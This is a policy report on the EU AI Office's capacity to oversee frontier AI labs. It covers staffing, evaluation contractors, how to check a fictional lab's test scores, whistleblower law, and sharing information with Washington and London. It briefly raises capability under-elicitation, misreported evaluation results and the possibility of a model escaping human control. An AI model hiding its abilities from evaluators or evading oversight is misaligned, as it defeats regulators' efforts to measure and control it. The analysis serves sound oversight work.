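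The AI Futures Project always presented the scenario as one plausible course of events, and it has since revised the dates in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for an automated coder was late 2029. He defined this as AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for software engineering. In the spring of 2026, the project moved his estimate earlier, to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

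If programming were automated in mid-2028, the AI Office would have nearly two years from the start of enforcement, in which it could complete several evaluations and learn from its mistakes. But the later date would help only with preparation. If progress then accelerated as it does in the scenario, milestones would still be a few months or less apart, and officials would have to rely on interim measures or on commitments they had already negotiated.

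Even a quick restriction on N4 would leave much of the danger these forecasters describe. If the Commission took N4 off the EU market, Northlight would lose customers, but its researchers in California could keep using N4 to build N5. The Commission could try to require safeguards on that work after an evaluation, though Northlight would argue that the Act does not cover it.

Other experts expect longer timelines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That survey predates most of the progress that now worries regulators, so it is weak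 evidence about the next few years. If the longer estimates are right, a two-year case is slow but tolerable, and the AI Office will have time to establish in court how much of a lab's research its powers cover.

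## Can the AI Office understand and check what it receives?

The AI Office has enough technical staff to read the labs' reports, but little capacity to find out what the reports omit or to repeat the tests behind them. It has not announced an evaluation of any frontier model under the powers it gained in August 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency has begun testing a frontier model, after months of negotiation with the lab that built it.

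### The staff

About 40 people work in the AI Safety unit, the part of the Office that supervises frontier models. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the Office, and that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the figure at 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from late September that again put the unit at about 40.

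ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would nearly double the unit. Two months later, the *New York Times* still counted about 40 people, so either the new staff had not arrived or the 38 were mostly the existing team.

The Office's other staff can offer only limited help with Model Reports. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists five other units. Four work on subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy, and the fifth handles regulation and compliance.

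Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top labs could easily earn seven figures. Staff must be EU citizens, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office then had just over 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. On Virkkunen's figures, it had probably still not reached that target six months after the deadline. The Office has still attracted some strong specialists, including the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute.

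The senior technical posts stayed empty for longer. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the safety unit had no head from the Office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Office filled the post only around the time enforcement began. Kroet reported that the advertised role had a particular focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models.

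The new adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His research prepares him well to judge whether a lab's evidence supports its safety argument, but he will need other specialists to tell him whether a biology test was realistic.

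The UK's AI Security Institute has more people and had more than twice the initial funding.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to frontier models | About 40 in the safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
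| Pay | Rigid EU scales | Above typical civil service levels |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law | Depends on the labs' agreement |

The AI Office's advantage in the last row partly makes up for its disadvantages in the others. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the institute had no power to require it. The AI Office could have demanded access, at least once the model was on the EU market, but would have had fewer people to make use of it. The AI Office can also use some of the institute's expertise for free, such as the technical guidance the institute published in October 2026 on gaps in how labs evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

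### Outside experts and contractors

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to people it could not hire. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. The Commission capped each nationality at three members but did not require EU citizenship, so the panel includes the American Miles Brundage and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

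The panel's members are experts, but their independence has limits. Bengio and Matthias Samwald, another member, helped write the Code they may now advise on enforcing. The Commission's list of members, updated in November, also includes Abate, so the Office's scientific adviser appears to sit on the panel that gives it independent advice. Another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that evaluates models for the Office under contract. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the members publish declarations of interest. But the overlaps still matter when the panel has to judge the Code or a contractor's tests.

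Contractors do the most practical work. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides this work into six lots. Five cover the Code's four specified risks and a fifth category, sociotechnical risks. In these lots, contractors define risk scenarios and danger thresholds with the Office, build tests, and brief officials on new models and methods. They can also carry out uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The sixth lot covers software and cloud infrastructure support for testing AI agents.

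Some of the new tests will be private to the Commission. This is an advantage because labs cannot train their models on the questions, even by accident.

The tender's total budget is modest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put it at €9.08 million, and a later procurement listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), estimated €9.33 million. If every contract lasts three years, as the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats does, the Office will spend about €3 million a year on all six. The Commission does not appear to have published how much computing power the Office can use, and testing an agent may mean running it for many hours on each task.

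FAR.AI leads the consortium for that contract, with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the risk-modelling group SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium's tasks include assessing frontier models, and SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the Office prepare the Code, won the lot on sociotechnical risks. The UK institute also buys expertise, as DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows, but it has a larger technical staff than the Office to check what its contractors deliver.

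None of the six lots specifically covers automated AI research. The loss-of-control contractor could cover it, because the Code treats such research as a possible source of that risk.

### How to read one test result

A result from Northlight, the fictional lab, shows what an official needs to know. Northlight has adopted the AI research tier from METR's template. A model reaches this tier at a 50% success rate on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. In its Model Report, Northlight states that N4 completed 19 of 50 such projects (38%) and concludes that N4 is below the tier.

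With only 50 projects, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to just over 50%, so N4's true success rate could already be at the tier.

The official then has to ask how hard Northlight tried to bring out N4's abilities. Suppose N4 ran out of time on nine of its 31 failed projects and refused another four, which involved training a small model to deceive. If Northlight counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, N4's score would rise to 23 out of 50. If N4 then completed three of the nine unfinished projects when given twice as long, it would have 26 successes and pass the tier.

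The human baseline could instead lower the score. Perhaps the experts who took eight hours had never seen the code before, and Northlight's own researchers can finish ten of the projects in an afternoon. Those ten would not belong in the test. If N4 had completed all of them, removing them would leave it with 16 successes out of 40.

| Cumulative corrections to N4's result | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
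| None | 19 of 50 | 38% |
| Count refusals as successes | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Allow more time for unfinished projects | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Remove projects that are too easy | 16 of 40 | 40% |

An official could make some of these corrections from documents alone. The Code requires the lab to describe its methods and any human baseline, and the Office could request a breakdown of the failures. The five random transcripts that the Code guarantees would help less, because there is only about a 35% chance that they would include any of the four refusals.

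Other corrections require access to the model. Only a new run can show whether N4 would finish more projects with more time. Counting refusals as successes is also only a cautious assumption, and testing a version of N4 with its safeguards removed would replace it with evidence. If that version failed all four projects, the refusals had not hidden any ability to complete them.

### Reading, noticing and checking

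The Office has enough staff to read the reports. If five labs each sent four Model Reports a year, the safety unit would have two people for every report. Many of them would be busy with guidance, incidents and investigations, but even a quarter of the unit could spend months of staff time on each report. The Office is more likely to lack specialist knowledge than time. One report may cover virology, hacking, persuasion and the inner workings of a model, and Virkkunen singled out only cybersecurity as a particular strength.

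Omissions from a report are much harder to notice. Unlike any lab, the Office can compare several labs' confidential reports. If four labs measured how much AI had sped up their research and Northlight did not, the gap would be obvious. Staff who have worked at a lab or at the UK institute will also know which tests a careful developer normally runs. But comparison cannot reveal something that only one lab has discovered. If Northlight had found a far more efficient way to train N5 and left it out of its report, nothing in its rivals' reports would give officials a reason to ask. The panel members best able to guess might never see Northlight's report, because their access is so narrow.

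The Office is weakest at checking claims by testing the model. Such a check requires obtaining the right version of the model, running it with suitable tools and working out why it failed. According to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report, the Office is still building the technical know-how for enforcement. Its contractors could probably repeat a biology test before long. Repeating N4's 50 research projects would be a bigger undertaking. It would need the people whom the labs pay most, those who understand frontier AI research well enough to tell a real failure from a badly designed test.

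### What the EU has tested so far

The best-known European test of a frontier model is the test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September 2026 that ENISA had received access to the model and was testing it. ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

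Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. The Commission had negotiated for access and credited its "constructive engagement" with the company, so it apparently did not use its power to demand access. That delay is longer than the two-month lead that METR found internal models had over public ones in early 2026, so Anthropic could have been using a better model by the time ENISA got access.

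The Commission has not said whether ENISA received a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, saw the model's written reasoning or could examine its weights. ENISA's results could help the AI Office judge the risk of cyberattacks, since ENISA supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. But ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, so it probably did not measure how well the model can do AI research.

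IAPP has also reported that OpenAI granted the Commission access to a new model, but an evaluation requires more than access. The Office's contractors may have assessed frontier models privately, but if so, nobody outside the Commission can tell how thorough those assessments were.

### Checking the labs' own figures

The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 wanted verification as well as tougher enforcement. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what the labs declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

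Random checks would be a practical way to start verifying evaluation results. Suppose Northlight reported 50 evaluations and misstated the results of five. If the Office repeated five of the 50, chosen at random, it would have about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the false results. Combined with a fine of up to 3% of turnover, that chance of detection might deter a lab from lying. Random checks would do less about poor elicitation, because officials who copied Northlight's methods would get the same misleadingly low score.

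The amount of computation used in training is harder to verify from the model itself. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens would need about 4 × 10^25 operations. An official with access to the weights could count the parameters but not the training tokens, so the Office would need training logs or records from the data centre.

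That effort would be worthwhile if a lab claimed to be just under the Act's threshold, but it would reveal little about Northlight, which admits to being well over the threshold. For early warning, the Office would do better to verify how much computing power Northlight uses for experiments that AI agents design and run.

### Putting officials inside the labs

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, as Martino Lena mentions. Teams working beside a lab's researchers could learn about unreleased models during development, without depending on what the lab chose to write down. The proposal therefore addresses omissions better than any increase in desk staff in Brussels.

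Anthropic has already tried something similar with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared these staff to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

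Those six people may be better placed to spot an omission at Anthropic than the whole AI Safety unit. They can also tell the public what they find, while the AI Office has to keep most of what it learns confidential. But METR cannot fine Anthropic or restrict a model, and it has access only with the company's consent. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators only days after withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release. She argues that regulators should not have to rely on a lab's good faith, or on luck, for decisions like these.

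An EU version would have legal force but be hard to staff. Teams of six at four labs would take 24 people, more than half of the present unit, and most of them would have to move to California. The Commission can already demand the same access that a lab's employees have when it evaluates a model, but a permanent presence would probably need a new law or the lab's agreement. The US government would probably object to European officials working inside American labs. Officials who spent years at a lab might also come to share its view of what is safe, or leave to work for the lab.

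A cheaper alternative would be for the AI Office to use METR's work. It could ask Anthropic for the unredacted version of each METR report and compare it with the lab's Model Report. This would cover only the labs that give METR access, and probably not those with the most to hide.

### Making the labs' choices visible

Martino Lena doubts that access or extra experts would be enough while the labs set the standards. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make a value judgement. These judgements might include whether to count refusals as successes, or whether to release a model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. Labs would record what they decided at each point and why, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. She would add the taxonomy to the next version of the Code and arrange it by the Code's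 existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release.

Its main benefit would be to make gaps visible. An official reading an ordinary report may not notice that Northlight never mentioned how it treated refusals, but would see a blank in a form with an entry for that decision. The Office could also compare labs and ask why one consistently made less cautious choices than the rest. The first version would take little work to produce, since Martino Lena took all her examples from public documents.

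However, a lab could fill in the form as vaguely as it fills in its plans for future models. An entry such as "We treated refusals in line with best practice" would be useless. The Office would also have to keep the list current, and it could list only the decisions it already knew about. Some weaknesses in a report concern facts rather than values. For example, a better form would not show whether N4 would have finished more projects with more time.

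## Can lab employees tell Brussels what their employers do not?

Anyone who works for a frontier lab, anywhere in the world, can report the lab anonymously to the AI Office. EU law protects them from retaliation only if they work in the EU or have a contract under the law of an EU country, and neither is normally true of researchers in California.

### The channels

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider can use it. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering.

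The Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and decides within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It reports back on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, a support group for AI whistleblowers. AIWI advised the Office on the tool but could not verify how well these protections work in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use.

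The Office's separate complaint tool is of little use to lab staff. Complainants must give their names, and the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of model providers' duties. A third channel accepts complaints about such breaches, but only from companies that build on another company's model.

Staff can also raise a concern inside the company. EU law requires employers with at least 50 workers to run a confidential reporting channel and to respond within three months. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous channel with monthly updates. An internal report may be the fastest way to correct an honest mistake, but it is much less likely to work when the concern is about a decision senior managers made.

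### Protection inside the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A single sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, links the two laws. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report.

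Suppose an employee in the Dublin office of Northlight, the fictional lab, learns on 1 December 2026 that colleagues have repeated N4's AI research test under fairer conditions. N4's score rose from 38% to 52%, past the lab's 50% tier. Managers plan to include only the lower score in January's Model Report.

The employee can report this before it happens, because the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". They need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers, and they keep their protection even if they turn out to be wrong. They can go to the AI Office without telling Northlight first.

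If Northlight then dismissed the employee, they would only have to show a court that they had made a report and suffered harm. The court would presume retaliation, and Northlight would have to prove that it had good reasons for the dismissal. A confidentiality agreement would not help the company, since nobody can sign away these rights. The employee could also disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. But the Directive does not override rules on classified information.

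artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that a report to a national authority will probably bring stronger protection than one to an EU body. The Directive itself promises the same protection for both. But the employee would have to enforce it in a national court under national law, and the Commission found in 2024 that several countries had implemented the Directive poorly, so the advice to consult a lawyer first is sound.

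The Directive normally protects people who go public only if they have first reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action in time. An internal report alone is not enough, although artificialintelligenceact.eu implies that it is. If the Dublin employee wrote to the AI Office on 1 December, the Office would have until 1 March 2027 to respond, which is six weeks after N4's release.

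The employee could go public immediately if they reasonably believed the breach might pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. They could also go public if reporting to the authorities would probably achieve nothing or would expose them to retaliation. A model about to escape human control would surely qualify as an imminent danger, but a misleading test score might not.

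### A researcher in San Francisco

The person who learns of the 52% score is more likely to be a researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive covers people who are based in the EU or have an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship. A French citizen in San Francisco with a Californian contract would therefore have no more protection than an American. AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* agree that a Californian employee could use the tool but would have no EU protection against retaliation.

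The Directive requires EU countries to prohibit retaliation, but it does not bind California. If Northlight fired the researcher, a European court would have no obvious basis for ordering the company to rehire them. The Commission would also struggle to fine Northlight for the dismissal, because its fining power concerns the duties of model providers. It could punish the lab for hiding the test result, but that would not restore the researcher's job.

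American law protects some reports, but probably not one made to the AI Office. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the AI Office, and someone who designs training runs may not count as one of these staff. AIWI notes that a report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission could be protected if the company had materially misled its shareholders. This requires a separate procedure, which remains open to someone who also reports to Brussels.

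A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. It would cover failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety as well as breaches of federal law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. But the recipients of protected reports listed in Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* are Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January.

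Trade secret law poses a greater danger to the researcher. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosure to an official in Brussels, so Northlight could sue if the researcher uploaded N4's test results to the tool. Federal law also makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without permission while knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A prosecution for reporting a safety problem to the EU seems unlikely, but a careful lawyer would mention the risk.

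The researcher has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement, which may cover information that is not a trade secret. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) argues that such agreements already deter AI staff from approaching even the US government. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that would conceal wrongdoing, but they have little precedent for reports to a foreign regulator about a breach of foreign law.

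The researcher's safest approach would be to see a lawyer, which the federal immunity covers, and then to send Brussels as little as possible. The researcher could leave out the results and just advise the AI Office to ask whether Northlight had repeated its AI research test, because officials could then formally demand the answer. This might still break the confidentiality agreement, but it would reveal far less than a copy of the test.

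For this researcher, anonymity matters more than any legal right, but it offers less protection when fewer people know the secret. If twelve people at Northlight had seen the 52% score, managers would infer from a pointed AI Office question that one of the twelve had probably talked. Officials could reduce that risk by asking every lab the same question.

### Dublin, Paris and Zurich

The same report has very different consequences for colleagues in different offices.

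| Workplace and contract | Does the Directive protect a report to the AI Office? | Could secrecy rules be used against the employee? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Californian contract | No | Yes, under the confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law |
| Dublin, Irish contract | Yes | No, if the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach |
| Paris, French contract | Yes | No, on the same condition |
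| Zurich, Swiss contract | No | Yes, and possibly under criminal law |

Zurich may be the worst of the four places from which to report to Brussels. Switzerland is outside the EU and has no comparable whistleblower law for private companies, and its criminal code prohibits passing business secrets to a foreign authority. A researcher who worked in Zurich on an Irish contract could claim protection under the Directive but would still risk prosecution in Switzerland.

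Employees in Dublin and Paris can report on the American parent company as well as their own office, because the Directive covers breaches at any organisation they deal with through work. But they may know less than their American colleagues. Someone who sells Northlight's products in Dublin is unlikely to hear about a repeated test in California. A researcher in Paris who shares code and internal messages with the Californian team could know as much as anyone there, so a lab's European research staff are the AI Office's best potential sources.

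### What could an employee report?

A rapid gain in capability does not in itself breach the AI Act, but a lab could break the rules in how it handles or describes that gain.

| What the employee knows | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| N5 has doubled the speed of Northlight's research | Not in itself |
| Northlight never notified the Commission that N5's training would pass 10^25 operations | Yes, if the lab intends to release N5 and the two weeks have passed |
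| Northlight left a relevant test result out of a Model Report | Probably |
| Managers gave the AI Office later dates for N5 than they use in their own plans | Probably, if they did so deliberately |
| Northlight keeps using N5 without the safeguards its Framework requires | Probably, if the Act covers internal models |
| Northlight gave a false answer to a formal request | Yes |

Northlight would plainly be breaking its commitment by omitting the test result, because the Code requires "all results" relevant to systemic risk. But the Directive protects reports about breaches of law, and the Code is not law. The employee would have to argue that Northlight had failed in its duty under the Act to assess systemic risk, or was concealing that failure. This argument is strong because the lab would be using an incomplete report as its proof of compliance. The Directive also covers conduct that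 defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. An employee of Meta, which has not signed the Code, could not point to a broken commitment and would have to rely on the Act alone.

For early warning, the most valuable tips may be about when a lab expects its models to reach new capability tiers. Suppose Northlight's Framework gives a 50% chance that N5 will pass the highest AI research tier by December 2027, but its managers allocate computing power using a plan that assumes this will happen by March. An employee could easily report this discrepancy, which no outside test could reveal.

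The Directive's protection is weakest for reports about internal models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a lab's internal use of a model. The requirement of reasonable belief should help employees, because it applies to the scope of the law as well as to the facts. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal models, so an employee who thought it did could hardly be unreasonable.

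The AI Office also invites disclosures that the Directive may not protect. Its tool accepts reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee could use it to report that N5 had doubled the speed of research and that this frightened them. But unless they also believed that Northlight was breaking the law, they might have no protection, even in Dublin.

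### The Code's clause on risk culture

Measure 8.3 of the Code could fill part of that gap. It commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and lists seven example signs of one. These include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company reminding workers of its whistleblower policy every year. The last is that the company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

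That example is broader than the Directive. It covers risks as well as breaches, so it would include a frightening but lawful gain in capability. It also has no geographical limit, so it would apply in San Francisco. But because it is only an example, a lab could retaliate against a whistleblower and still argue that its risk culture was healthy on the other six counts. The example therefore falls well short of the legal protection that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed.

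A signatory could turn the example into a real protection by stating in its employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that staff may report systemic risks to the AI Office. Trade-secret law punishes unauthorised disclosure, so the company's permission would remove most of the legal risk for a Californian researcher. If the company also promised not to retaliate, the researcher could go to an American court to enforce that promise. The AI Office cannot impose such a clause, but it could ask every signatory whether it has one.

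### What staff did in 2026

The employees who spoke out in 2026 mostly resigned, wrote in public or talked to journalists. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk afterwards. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer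 quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

None of these people is known to have reported to Brussels, but this is weak evidence about the whistleblower tool because a successful anonymous report would leave no public trace. Someone in California may find going public more attractive, because a general warning about extinction reveals no trade secret, can reach millions of people in a day and does not have to identify a breach of European law. But such a warning gives a regulator little to investigate, unlike the outside researchers' evidence about RubyGems.

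The disclosure closest to what the AI Office needs came on 24 November, when Axios reported that more than two dozen sources had described fears at OpenAI and Anthropic that unreleased models were too dangerous to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The AI Office may have no Model Report on those models yet. It can still ask both companies what their employees have seen, even if no whistleblower has reported to it directly.

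## Can what Brussels knows reach Washington, London or other governments?

The leading labs are American, so the US government is better placed than the European Commission to act on a warning about one of them. But the Code does not give the US government any Model Reports, and the AI Office can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that protects its confidentiality. In December 2026, when two labs announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the information went first to Washington and then to London, while EU officials struggled to find out what had happened.

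Suppose Northlight, the fictional lab, is based in California and has told the AI Office that N5 may pass the lab's highest AI research tier by July. The AI Office could restrict N4 in Europe, but American officials could visit Northlight's data centres, help protect N5 from foreign spies or ask Congress for new powers. British officials have a larger team to test the model. Both governments would benefit from seeing the forecast.

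### What the Act allows

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. They may do so only when the exchange is necessary, respects the EU's international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement, with one country or several, that guarantees adequate protection. The article does not list qualifying countries. It also creates no duty to share, so Washington could not demand Northlight's report.

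The EU has agreements on protecting classified information with the US (dating from 2007), the UK and Canada. The Commission might be able to share a Model Report under these agreements if it classified the report. But they were written for governments' secrets, and a lab could argue that its trade secrets need a separate arrangement.

A lab could also dispute whether the body receiving the information counts as a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could probably make the best use of a Model Report, but neither regulates anyone. The UK institute is a research body inside a government department, and CAISI is part of the American standards agency. The Commission could reply that Article 78(5) exists to protect secrets, and that a testing institute can protect them as well as a regulator can.

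Not everything the AI Office might want to send would need an arrangement.

| What the AI Office might send abroad | Is an arrangement needed? |
|---|---|
| A way of testing how well models do AI research | No, unless it reveals a lab's own methods |
| A statement that several labs expect rapid progress | Probably not |
| N4's scores in the AI Office's own tests | Probably, because they come from confidential access |
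| Northlight's forecast dates for N5 | Yes, unless Northlight consents |
| The full Model Report | Yes, unless Northlight consents |

The quickest route is probably to get the lab's consent, though a lab with something to hide would refuse. In merger cases, the Commission routinely asks companies for waivers so that it can discuss their documents with American competition officials. It could ask each signatory for a similar waiver covering its Model Reports, or urge Northlight to send the report to CAISI directly.

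A general warning is the next best option. Article 78(4), which protects the Commission's right to issue warnings, also mentions "cross-border cooperation". That phrase is unlikely to cover sending lab secrets outside the EU, because paragraph 5 would have little purpose if it did. But officials could probably tell Washington that at least one lab expected to automate most of its research within months. There are so few frontier labs that American officials could then ask each of them.

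A formal arrangement could take far too long to negotiate. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had confidentiality arrangements for medicines since 2003, but the FDA did not agree to share trade secrets from its factory inspections until 2017.

### Shared methods and shared findings

The existing links between governments mostly concern methods. The EU belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, which it founded in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Earlier that year, several members jointly tested AI agents, mainly to compare testing methods rather than to judge particular models.

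The AI Office's first technical dialogue with CAISI's predecessor, in July 2024, was also about topics far removed from any lab's secrets: watermarks for AI-generated content, computing infrastructure for governments and uses of AI for the public good. The G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, run by the OECD, publishes what companies volunteer, so it isn't a channel for confidential reports.

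Shared methods are still useful. If British and EU officials use the same test of AI research skills, each can interpret the other's results without repeating the work. But officials get no warning from a test until somebody runs it on a new model and shares the score.

The UK and the US have shared findings as well as methods. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published results for each. In August of that year the American institute had signed agreements with both companies, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, but they gave the labs an established way to discuss unreleased models with Washington. The Code does not require the labs to discuss such models in detail with Brussels.

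In October 2026 Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. Informal contacts are a poor substitute for such cooperation. For example, the Scientific Panel's American and Canadian members could not lawfully pass a lab's secrets to their own governments.

### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators and suppliers of American national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It did so because AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the agency. The NSA did not name the systems.

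Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. They are withholding their methods and plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but recommended a faster switch (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

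Governments differed in what they could tell their citizens.

| Government | How it learned of the weaknesses | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| United States | From the labs | The discoveries affect some systems now in use |
| United Kingdom | From the US government | The discovery is new and valid, and poses no immediate threat |
| Germany | Unclear | Users should strengthen their encryption |
| European Commission | Unclear | It shares the NSA's concerns |

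The British statement, reported in The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), is the most informative, because an agency could confirm that the discovery was valid only if it had received details or trusted someone who had. Germany's cybersecurity agency issued its own call on 3 December, after the NSA's, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026).

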